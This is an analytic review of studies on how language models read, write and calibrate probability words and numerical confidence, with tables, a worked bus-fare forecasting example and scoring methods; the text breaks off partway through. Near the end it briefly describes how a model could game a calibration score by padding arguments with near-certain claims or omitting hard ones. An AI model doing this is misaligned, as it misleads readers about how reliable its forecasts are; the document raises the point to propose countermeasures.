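Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn probability words mainly from the human writing in their training data, whereas an American analyst who writes "likely" can consult an official table. The models now write hedged arguments, and researchers use them to turn other writers' hedges into numbers. In both cases, a scorer needs to know whether a model's numbers for these words match those of human readers.

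### Model readings and the human benchmark

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) repeated the classic survey with 19 models in place of people. Each model gave ten answers for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain," using whole numbers from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected from 20 studies of people.

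On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and almost all of them agreed on "impossible," "even chance" and "certain." They assigned most of the other words higher probabilities than the human benchmark. The gap was largest for "possible," which averaged about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about that word.

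The choice of benchmark may account for part of the upward shift. The benchmark's human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 percent, and the models' averages to about 96. But the medians in Kucharski's newer and much larger quiz were 75 and 20, which add up to 95. Compared with those medians, the models' readings of this pair would hardly look inflated. Wark's analysts most often answered 50 for "possibly," also close to the models' figure. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that human usage may have changed since the studies behind their benchmark.

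They also suggest that models inflate negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. The evidence is weak, because the difference averaged only 2.1 points and was at the edge of statistical significance.

Language models have only recently begun to match people's understanding of probability words, even roughly. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, gave two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of sentences that differed only in the probability word. One word fit the probability that people had given the statement, and the other was at least 40 points off. GPT-2 favored the right sentence 46 percent of the time and RoBERTa 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. Two human annotators were right about 90 percent of the time. RoBERTa reached 84 percent after training on examples of the task.

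Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared later models with the 123 people in *Perception of Probability Words*. GPT-4 matched them on "almost certain" and "about even" but differed significantly on 12 of 17 expressions, while the older GPT-3.5 differed significantly on 11. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts. The study also covered two Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, but all the models it tested are now out of date.

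### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues infer from the upward shift that people will underestimate the probabilities that models' words stand for. If a medical chatbot calls side effects "unlikely," a patient may feel safer than the model's probability justifies. The inference assumes that a word stands for the same probability when a model writes it as when it reads it, which their round-trip test examines.

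1. The researchers draw a number between 0 and 100 at random and ask the model for the word or short phrase that best describes it as a probability.
2. In a separate query, they ask the model what probability that phrase represents.
3. The error is the distance between the two numbers. If a model calls 85 percent "very likely" and then reads "very likely" as 90, the error is 5 points.

They ran 150 such trials per model. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points, because the starting numbers are spread evenly over the scale. Even a perfectly consistent model can't reach zero, since each phrase has to cover several numbers. If a model uses k different answers, its average error can't fall below 25/k. With five answers, for example, a model does best by dividing the scale into bands 20 points wide and answering with the midpoint of each,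 which is 5 points off on average.

| Average round-trip error | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 10 points | GPT-5.5 (the lowest, at 4.49), GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 26B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4-mini |
| 10 to 25 points | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 8B |
| Over 25 points | Qwen 14B, GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B (the highest, at 27.71) |

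GPT-5.5 gave 15 different answers, so its error had to be at least about 1.7 points. The four models in the last row did worse than a model that ignored the question. The researchers could not distinguish Mistral 7B's results from a random pairing of its inputs and outputs. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B were already old when Petridis and colleagues tested them, and newer releases have since overtaken even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

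A low error shows that a model reads and writes probability words consistently, but not that it uses them as people do. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 90 percent and read it back as 90 would get a perfect score. The test also gives the model the probability, whereas a model that hedges a claim in an argument has to estimate the probability itself.

### What changes when a model gives reasons

In a second version of the survey, Petridis and colleagues asked the models to give a short reason with each number. For most words, each model's ten answers then varied less, but the models differed more from one another.

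One possible explanation is that having to justify a number makes each model use one sense of the word consistently, but different models use different senses. Suppose two models each give answers between 40 and 60 percent for "possible", averaging 50, when they give no reasons. If one always answers 40 and the other always answers 60 when they give reasons, each model's answers stop varying, but the gap between their averages grows from 0 to 20 points.

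The researchers did not test this explanation, and the prompt gives some reason to doubt it. The prompt listed the number before the reason, so a model that followed this order answered before writing its reason, though it may have reasoned beforehand without showing it. The prompt also told models to phrase everything as the chance that the event does happen, which could have made the answers more consistent even if the reasons had no effect.

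Exceptions included several of the stronger models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, whose answers for "possible" varied more when they gave reasons, perhaps because different replies took the word in different senses. GPT-5.4-nano put "impossible" near zero in some replies, at 50 percent in others and at 90 percent in at least one. GPT-OSS-20B once put "almost certain" at 1 percent because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

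A scorer who uses a model to interpret probability words should therefore not treat its consistent answers as evidence that readers agree. One model may answer 75 ten times in a row, while another may answer 60 just as consistently.

### Numbers fitted to correct answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did not ask models what the words meant. They had models answer test questions with hedges, checked the answers, and looked for the numbers that would best predict which answers were correct. Each hedge has one number, and an answer with several hedges gets their average, c. The method chooses the numbers that minimize

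average of [−z × ln(c) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − c)]

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the logarithmic score. If a phrase always appears alone, the score is lowest when its number equals the share of correct answers. A phrase whose answers are correct 36 times in 100 gets 0.36. The method also adds a small penalty that pulls similarly worded phrases toward similar numbers.

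The table shows some results for GPT-4o, now superseded, on a set of science exam questions. The human figures are averages from earlier surveys.

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses these phrases in a fundamentally different way from people. But the fitted numbers measure how reliable its answers were, not what it meant by the phrases. As with human writers, we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether GPT-4o uses "very likely" for low probabilities or is badly overconfident. Petridis and colleagues questioned GPT-4o directly and found a round-trip error of only about 7 points, which favors overconfidence or noise over unusual meanings.

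The prompt may also have weakened the link between the models' hedges and their confidence. It instructed the models to include uncertainty expressions in their answers and supplied a list of them, so a model might have added "very likely" only because it had to include a hedge.

Some of the values are too odd to be good estimates even of reliability. Eight phrases in GPT-4o's full table, including "very likely," "because" and "can," all have the value 0.355. On medical questions, GPT-3.5's values are 0.997 for "likely," 0.008 for "highly likely" and 0.999 for "not definite."

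Small samples can produce such values. If answers containing a certain word are correct 70 percent of the time, there is a 9 percent chance that the first two are both wrong, and a fit to those two alone would assign the word a probability of 0. Duan and colleagues added the penalty because rare phrases get unstable values. Rarity is a plausible reason for the 0.000 for "likely," but the paper gives no counts for individual phrases and uses "likely" as an example of a common one.

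Averaging can also distort the values. Suppose "likely" appears only in answers that also contain "absolutely certain," which has a value of 1, and half of those answers are correct. The two values must average about 0.5 to fit the data, so "likely" gets 0 even though half the answers containing it were correct.

The fitted numbers can still help flag unreliable answers. When the human table was used to score GPT-4o's answers to grade-school math problems, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one only 41 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The fitted table raised this to about 60 percent. It is the better choice for deciding which of a model's answers to check, but it can't show whether the model's wording was too confident.

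### How a model's own view affects its reading of a hedge

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belém and colleagues tested whether a model interprets someone else's hedge differently depending on whether it treats the claim as true. According to Petridis and colleagues, the study found that models took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true than to one they treated as false. People showed the same bias, but to a much smaller degree.

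A model with this bias can improve the writer's score through its own knowledge when it acts as the reader, just as an informed human reader can. In the earlier example of 100 "likely" claims, 65 of them true, a fixed reading of 65 percent gave a Brier score of 0.2275. If a model knew which claims were true and read "likely" as 75 percent for those and 55 percent for the others, the score would improve to 0.1465.

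The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at separating a speaker's confidence from their own, but they also encode more facts, so any remaining bias would favor true claims more reliably.

### Training a model to hedge by a table

Developers can train a model to follow a table of hedges instead of working out what it already means by them. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models, OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 13B and Tülu 3 8B. They had each model answer every training question ten times and measured how often its answers contradicted one another. They then added a hedge to each answer based on how consistent it was with the other attempts, and trained the model on the hedged answers. In their nine-level table, "likely" covers 55 to 70 percent and "very likely"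 80 to 90, so an answer received the hedge "likely" if 60 percent of the other attempts did not contradict it.

A hedge counts as faithful if it matches the model's consistency. GPT-5 rated the confidence expressed by each hedge. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means that hedges and consistency are unrelated. Training raised OLMo2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the untrained model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. The share of correct answers fell slightly, from 23.6 to 21.9 percent.

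Because consistency does not guarantee accuracy, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to call it "certain," a limitation that Eikema and colleagues acknowledge.

The results are also weak evidence about human readers, because the judge's instructions used the same table as the training, and people who read a model's answers will not have those instructions. When the researchers used a different set of nine phrases and changed the judge's instructions to match, the score was 0.80, so a model can evidently learn either set. The new set used "reasonably possible" instead of "likely" for 55 to 70 percent, although Duan and colleagues' table of human readings puts "reasonably possible" at 50 percent.

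The original table can also produce misleading sentences. It assigns "impossible" to answers with a consistency of 10 percent or less, and about a third of the trained 13B model's answers contained that word. In the sentence "it is impossible that she directed the film", the model is giving her name as its answer, and "impossible" means only that it gave different names on other attempts. A reader will take the sentence as a denial that she directed the film.

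### Rewriting hedges for simulated readers

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a language model's answers without changing the model. The system treats each hedging phrase as a distribution of readings, with an average and a spread.

1. Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stand in for human readers. They rate the confidence of sentences that contain each phrase, with up to 180 ratings per phrase.
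2. The system estimates the confidence of a new answer, for example from how often 20 attempts at the question agree. It then adjusts the estimate according to how often earlier answers with similar estimates were correct.
3. It finds the phrases whose distributions are closest to the adjusted estimate, and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites the answer with them.

Yeh and colleagues tested the system on answers from the three reader models and from GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B. It reduced calibration error by up to 58 percent when they trained and tested it on the same kind of questions. But the three models that built the dictionary of phrases also judged the rewritten answers. If they misread a phrase in the same way both times, the errors cancel out, and the answer scores as well calibrated even though it would not be for a human reader.

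The researchers compared the three models' ratings with human ratings and found a correlation of about 0.85. The models therefore put phrases in much the same order as people, but a correlation does not detect a constant error. Readers who rated every phrase 15 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. Llama and Mistral models of similar size also failed the round-trip test, though Yeh and colleagues gave their models examples of human ratings as a guide.

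The spread for each phrase is even harder to interpret because it combines differences between sentences, between the three models, and between repeated runs of the same model. None of these necessarily matches the disagreement among human readers.

The same paper proposes a measure of how much the truth should surprise readers. It treats the distribution of readings as a belief, updates that belief with the outcome, and multiplies the size of the change by how closely readers agreed. If readers take a phrase to mean 75 percent on average, the formula gives these values, where lower is better:

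| Spread of readings (standard deviation) | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 31 points | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The new measure gives a better value to a phrase that readers disagree about than to one they agree on, whether the answer is right or wrong, whereas disagreement worsens the expected Brier score. A system minimizing the new measure could therefore improve its results by choosing vaguer phrases. Yeh and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it as a training target.

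### Choosing words for known probabilities

A fairer way to test how models write hedges is to give them the probability and see which word they choose. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities that a forecasting program might have produced, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a flood. Each model had to choose one of seven words for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. ICD 203 makes a similar distinction between likelihood and analytic confidence.

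Their "calibration" score measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving some words unused. It does not compare probabilities with outcomes. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1. The next best were Qwen3-32B at 0.78 and Qwen3-4B at 0.70. The other models were DeepSeek-R1 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.4 also chose the same word whenever it saw the same list, and its choices were on average only 8 points from the midpoints of the ranges experts had set for the words. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, so its result is better evidence about current systems than the smaller models' weak results are.

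All nine models did poorly on uncertainty, with none scoring above 0.40, and they mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain." The low scores may overstate the failure, because the simulated predictions were all fairly precise, with standard deviations of at most about 7 points, and there is no standard for whether a spread of 7 points is "somewhat uncertain" or "highly uncertain." Calling them all "somewhat certain" would be defensible but would get a low score.

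The definition of uncertainty also lowered the scores. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined it by a setting in their simulation that only partly determines how spread out the numbers are. When they used the spread itself, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. That is still far below its score for likelihood, so a scorer has more reason to trust a leading model when it says "very likely" than when it says "highly uncertain."

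### Human readings of model hedges in seven languages

Models write hedges in many languages, and people may interpret those hedges differently. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write hedged answers in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. For 80 answers in each language, up to ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to its answer. They judged only the wording, not whether the answer was right.

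The average range was 39 to 61 percent in English, 47 to 69 in Italian and 34 to 60 in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the weakest hedges, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the strongest. However, GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

For 25 percent of the Japanese phrases and 14 percent of the English ones, people disagreed so much that their ranges fell into separate groups with a gap between them. Some of the Japanese cases were double hedges, such as one that means roughly "I can't say for certain, but it may be A." The true disagreement may be greater, because the researchers excluded people whose readings of clearly strong or weak phrases seemed implausible.

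Terranova and colleagues used the human ratings to test three automatic ways of turning a hedge into a number. The simplest finds the most similar phrases that people have already rated and averages their ratings. Its average error was 7.5 points. A small language model that the researchers trained for the task was off by 15.2 points, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, by 18.3. An error of 7.5 points can turn 75 percent, which is "likely" under ICD 203, into 82.5 percent, which is "very likely."

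They also found that overall calibration error was nearly the same with the simple method (0.476) as with human ratings (0.493). But this check counted every answer as correct, so it mostly shows that the average readings were similar. The method could read half the phrases too high and half too low and still produce a similar calibration error.

They then scored the calibration of 23 open model variants from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families, using hedges and other signs of confidence. Overall, calibration was better in English than in every other language tested except French, where the difference was not significant. The automatic method supplied the numbers for the hedges, and its errors may differ between languages.

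### How the table or the judge can change the verdict

An automatic scorer for hedged arguments has to convert probability words into numbers, using either a table or a model that acts as the reader. Suppose an argument calls 100 claims "possible," and 44 of them prove true. The writer looks underconfident by 7 points if the scorer takes "possible" to mean 37 percent, the human average that Petridis and colleagues used, but overconfident by 7 points if it uses their models' average of 51 percent.

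The tables in these studies differ at least as much:

| Source of the numbers | "Possible" | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, human surveys | 46% | 66% | 85% |
| Eikema and colleagues, training table | 40–55% | 55–70% | 80–90% |
| Duan and colleagues, fitted to GPT-4o | – | 0% | 36% |

Some verdicts hold under any reasonable table. If only 40 of 100 "very likely" claims prove true, the writer is clearly overconfident under the first two rows. The third row would make the writer look slightly underconfident, because its number was set by GPT-4o's errors. A scorer can therefore leave out tables fitted to outcomes, try several tables based on human readers, and call the writer overconfident only if the result is the same under all of them.

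A model judge needs different precautions. If the same model writes an argument and scores it, the scoring can miss differences between how the model and human readers interpret probability words. A model that uses "possible" for 51 percent and reads it as 51 percent will score its own "possible" forecasts as well calibrated when 51 percent of them come true, even if human readers took the word to mean 37 percent. In effect, such a judge estimates the probability the writer intended, but the critic of a published argument usually needs the probability readers infer. A judge from a different model family may help, but the averages that Petridis and colleagues report suggest that many models read "possible" as a similarly high probability.

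A scorer could keep the judge's knowledge of the subject out of the score by moving the hedge into a sentence whose truth the judge can't know. Yeh and colleagues used such sentences, for example "The neighbour is home," to build their dictionary. But people read "likely" differently depending on how common or serious the event is, and a neutral sentence removes that context too.

The most direct check is to have people assign probabilities to a sample of the original sentences and compare each number with the judge's. If the judge's numbers are consistently 10 points too high, the scorer can subtract 10. If they are too high for true claims and too low for false ones, no single correction will work, and the scorer should use the human numbers instead.

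## Numerical confidence in machine-written arguments

A scorer needs a translation table or a model judge only when the writer has not given a numerical probability. One proposal would require language models to attach a numerical probability to each claim in their arguments that someone could later check. This would make clear what probability the text expresses, but it would not guarantee that the probability is accurate or that readers would use it well.

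### One argument in words and in numbers

Suppose a city will make its buses free in 2027 with a state grant. In December 2026, someone asks a language model whether the buses should stay free after that. The model writes:

> Free buses are likely to attract more riders, and the state may then renew the grant that pays for them. They would also make the city fairer, and they may revive its downtown. The buses will therefore likely stay free after the trial, and the city should keep them free.

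A scorer would struggle to score this paragraph in 2028. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 percent under ICD 203, and "may" has no agreed number. The claims are also vague. If ridership rises 3 percent, the free buses may have attracted the extra riders, or the city may have gained them anyway. "After the trial" has no date, and it is unclear how to score the forecast if the state renews half the grant.

A numerical version separates the claims and gives each checkable one an outcome, a date and a probability.

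| Claim | What would settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ridership rises | The transit agency counts at least 10% more trips in January–June 2027 than in January–June 2026 | 80% |
| The state renews the grant | By September 30, 2027, the state announces at least as much money for 2028 as for 2027 | 70% if ridership rises, 20% if not; 60% overall |
| The buses stay free | The adult fare on every city route is zero on February 1, 2028 | 90% if the state renews the grant, 15% if not; 60% overall |
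| Free buses make the city fairer | Nothing, until someone defines "fairer" | None |
| Free buses revive downtown | No agreed test | None |
| The city should keep the buses free | Nothing | None |

The overall figures follow from the others. For the grant, 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60. For the fare, 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60, if ridership affects the fare only through the grant. Anyone can check this arithmetic before any outcome is known. If the model had given the buses a 75 percent chance of staying free, that figure would have been 15 points higher than its other estimates imply. The paragraph with "likely" and "may" is too vague to check for this kind of inconsistency.

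Suppose that ridership rises 12 percent, but the state ends the grant and the city brings back the fare. The squared errors on the three overall probabilities are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.253. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time, but it is very weak evidence of bad judgment, because the expected score would have been 0.213 even if all three probabilities had been exactly right.

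The conditional probabilities show that the forecast was wrong about the state's decision, not the city's. Ridership rose, so the scorer can score the 70 percent given to grant renewal in that case, which gets a poor 0.49. The state then ended the grant, so the scorer can also score the 15 percent given to free buses without it, which gets a good 0.02.

Measuring calibration takes many such arguments. With 100 independent claims at 60 percent, chance alone moves the share that come true by about 5 points in either direction, so a scorer could barely detect overconfidence of 10 points. Claims in the same argument are not independent. When the grant fails, free fares usually fail too, so 100 arguments with three claims each provide less information than 300 independent claims.

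### Claims with no outcome to score

Half of the claims in the table have no number. "The city should keep the buses free" is a value judgment, so 85 percent beside it would not be the probability of any event in 2028. A model would do better to state the value openly, for instance by writing that the city should keep the buses free if it cares more about low fares than about frequent service.

A measurable definition of "fairer" can make a claim about fairness checkable. For example, the model might forecast that the poorest fifth of households will spend a smaller share of their income on travel in 2027 than in 2026. But the score would then measure the accuracy of a forecast about household spending, not fairness. A critic who thinks it unfair to tax people who never ride the bus could accept the result and still reject the claim about fairness.

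The claim about downtown is causal, so the outcome of a forecast can't settle it alone. A forecast that fewer than 8 percent of downtown shops will be empty at the end of 2027 can be checked, but shops may fill because a large employer moves in, or close in a recession that free buses made milder. Few policy arguments come with a test of the cause. Here the city would need a comparison, such as free buses in randomly chosen districts, and both sides would have to agree beforehand on what difference would count.

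The requirement therefore covers only part of an argument, and not always the part in dispute. Two readers could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what the city should do.

### What tests of stated numbers have found

A stated number is informative if it tends to be higher for true claims than for false ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 ways to estimate a model's confidence from its output alone. Four of them use what the model writes about its confidence, and one of those four uses a table to convert hedges into numbers. The results below are averages across four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) and three sets of short-answer questions.

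| What the model writes | Discrimination, one attempt | Discrimination, five attempts | Calibration error, one attempt | Calibration error, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, an answer and a number | 72% | 81% | 23 points | 12 points |
| Two candidate answers, each with a number | 75% | 82% | 21 points | 12 points |
| Several candidate answers whose numbers add up to 100% | 77% | 83% | 14 points | 9 points |
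| An answer with a hedge | 70% | 79% | 25 points | 15 points |

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would give 50 percent. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

Numbers did better than hedges, but averaging over several attempts mattered more. Hedges averaged over five attempts discriminated better than any numerical method with one attempt. A rule that only requires a model to give a number once would miss most of the available improvement.

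The wording of the request also mattered, especially on hard questions. Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter of the questions correctly in one set that required combining several facts, as an argument does. Its calibration error was 64 points when it gave one number after reasoning, but 20 points when it had to divide 100 percent among several candidate answers and "none of the above." A similar request about the bus argument would ask for the probabilities that the buses stay free, that the old fare returns, and that something else happens.

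Averaging over repeated attempts can also make calibration worse. On a set of easy questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly 96 percent of the time, averaging raised its calibration error from 1 point to 11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent answers pulled its confidence below its accuracy.

Stronger models have given mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores on multiple-choice questions from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models beat the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A model's Brier score also improves when it gets more answers right, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 came first despite being underconfident on all four question types.

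Other models give nearly every answer a confidence close to 100 percent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions whose evidence was either clean or buried. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 percent or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5 percent, but only about 83 percent of them were correct, so its error rate was more than ten times what its confidence implied. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated with clean evidence, but mildly overconfident with buried evidence. Both models now have successors.

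A scorer can correct the average by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's 98 percent as 83 percent, but this doesn't restore discrimination. If a model writes 98 percent beside every premise, a reader still can't tell which premise is weakest, which is often what the reader of an argument most needs to know.

Overconfidence was greatest on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to select open problems in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least an even chance of resolving. On average, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7 percent, but it resolved 10.3 percent of the problems. Resolving a tenth of them is impressive, but its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, and a forecast of 10.3 percent for every problem would have earned a better score of 0.092.

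The model's numbers carried a little information, because they tended to be higher for the problems it resolved. If the scorer subtracted the average excess of 51 points from every number, the Brier score would fall to about 0.087. That is only about 0.005 better than the score from assigning every problem the overall success rate, and the scorer needed the outcomes to calculate how much to subtract.

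Some of the overconfidence probably comes from selecting problems by the model's own estimates. If those estimates contain random errors, the problems rated above 50 percent will include many that the model has overrated. The same thing happens when a model chooses its own premises for an argument, since it will tend to pick those it rates too highly.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Questions about future events are closer to the bus argument than quiz questions are. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares professional forecasters with AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

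The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, 0.26 points is the difference between 60.2 and 60 percent. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, or 73 percent against 60. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only the best bots came close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different benchmark.

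These results are good evidence that the numbers AI systems produce need not be arbitrary. Once someone has defined an outcome and a date, the best bots can forecast about as well as professionals. But the tournament does not test most of what the proposal would require. The organizers wrote the questions, whereas a model writing an argument has to find the claims that matter and define them fairly. The score also doesn't measure the reasoning behind a forecast, so a bot could make a good estimate that the grant has a 60 percent chance and support it with false statements about the state budget. Finally, people built the best bots to forecast, and a chatbot that adds percentages while writing an essay may estimate each one much less carefully.

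### Numbers written to fill a space

A model required to give a number will give one even if it has no basis for it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that stated confidence is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

An experiment in Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives the objection some support. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model either committed to its answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or replied "I don't know." The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The average difference was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction.

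In the four models that answered without first reasoning at length, numerical confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 more than 98 percent of the time, but none of the four models answered even half the questions correctly.

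Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its commitment to its answer. If so, a model that has just written three paragraphs in favor of a conclusion may give that conclusion a high probability because the model has already committed to it. Kumaran tested answers to questions, not arguments, so this is only a plausible extension. Asking for the probability before the model writes the argument, or in a separate query without the argument, might avoid this effect.

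Stated numbers still carry some information about correctness. The models more often declined to commit when their answers were wrong, so even a measure of commitment is related to correctness. In the models that reasoned first, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than internal probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, though internal probabilities capture only part of such a model's uncertainty.

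The proposal also doesn't have to rely on the number the model writes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, reports that the model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated confidence does. Developers could take the published number from such internal signals, from repeated attempts, or from a correction fitted to earlier outcomes. A reader doesn't need to know where a number came from if claims marked 70 percent have come true about 70 percent of the time. But that record supports new numbers only for similar claims, since a model with a good record on trivia may have a poor one on state budgets.

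### Confidence for each sentence of a long text

Most of these tests involve one short answer. *LoVeC* (2025) describes a way to train models to write longer texts with a confidence score on each sentence. The method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better output. It does not penalize false statements to which the model gives low scores.

*LoVeC* scores sentences because this gives more detail than one score for a whole passage. Splitting the text into single claims would give more detail still, but it takes an extra step and produces results that people find harder to interpret. Scoring by sentence works for a list of facts, but sentences in an argument often join several claims. Take "Ridership will rise, so the state will renew the grant." Using the numbers in the bus table, the right score for this sentence could be

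- 80 percent, for the rise in ridership;
- 60 percent, for the renewal;
- 56 percent, for both (0.80 × 0.70);
- 70 percent, for the renewal if ridership rises.

A scorer who sees only "60%" after a sentence has a precise probability but has to guess which claim it refers to. An argument should therefore specify the claim to which each probability applies.

Accurate confidence scores would not by themselves make a text reliable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. For example, a 10 percent score for a premise may be well calibrated, but the model should usually leave such an unlikely premise out of the argument.

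When discrimination is weak, removing doubtful claims also removes many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is well calibrated but wrong 25 percent of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it would drop at least 38 of the 75 correct ones, along with most of the wrong ones.

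### Incoherent numbers and easy claims

A model can give every premise a sensible number and still give the conclusion one that does not follow. Combining the numbers automatically is not a sure remedy. One of the methods that Wang and Zhang tested, ArgLLMs, generates arguments for and against an answer, asks the model to rate each one, and combines the ratings. If a claim has an initial rating c and two supporting arguments rated a and b, the method calculates

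support = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

new rating = c + support × (1 − c)

With all three ratings at 0.60, the support is 0.84 and the claim rises from 0.60 to about 0.94. If the model also writes one opposing argument rated 0.60, the method subtracts 0.60 from the support, and the claim rises only to about 0.70. The result depends heavily on how many arguments the model writes for each side, and the formula counts two versions of the same argument as separate support. Wang and Zhang also warn that overconfident ratings of individual arguments can carry through to the final number.

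Conditional probabilities like those in the bus table are a better basis, because the rules of probability then determine the probability of the conclusion. A simple program could check every argument and return those whose numbers are inconsistent. A model can still make its conclusion look more probable by raising the conditional probabilities, and consistent numbers can all be wrong. But a reader can then see which assumption the conclusion depends on and dispute it.

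A model could also improve its score by adding claims that are almost certain. The three bus forecasts had a Brier score of 0.253. If the model adds seven claims at 99 percent, such as "the city will still have a bus service in June," and all seven come true, the average falls to 0.076, although its original forecasts are no better. Splitting an easy claim into several has the same effect.

Scorers can counter this by comparing each forecast with a simple reference, such as the base rate, and adding up the improvements. A claim then adds nothing to the score if the model and the reference both assign it 99 percent. The model could still leave out claims on which it is likely to score badly, as human authors can. Only having someone else choose the claims, as Metaculus does, reliably prevents this. For a published argument, a critic could list the premises the conclusion depends on and ask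 the model for a probability for each.

### What readers do with a model's confidence

A good numerical confidence estimate is useless if readers ignore or misunderstand it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence its wording alone conveys to readers. In their experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

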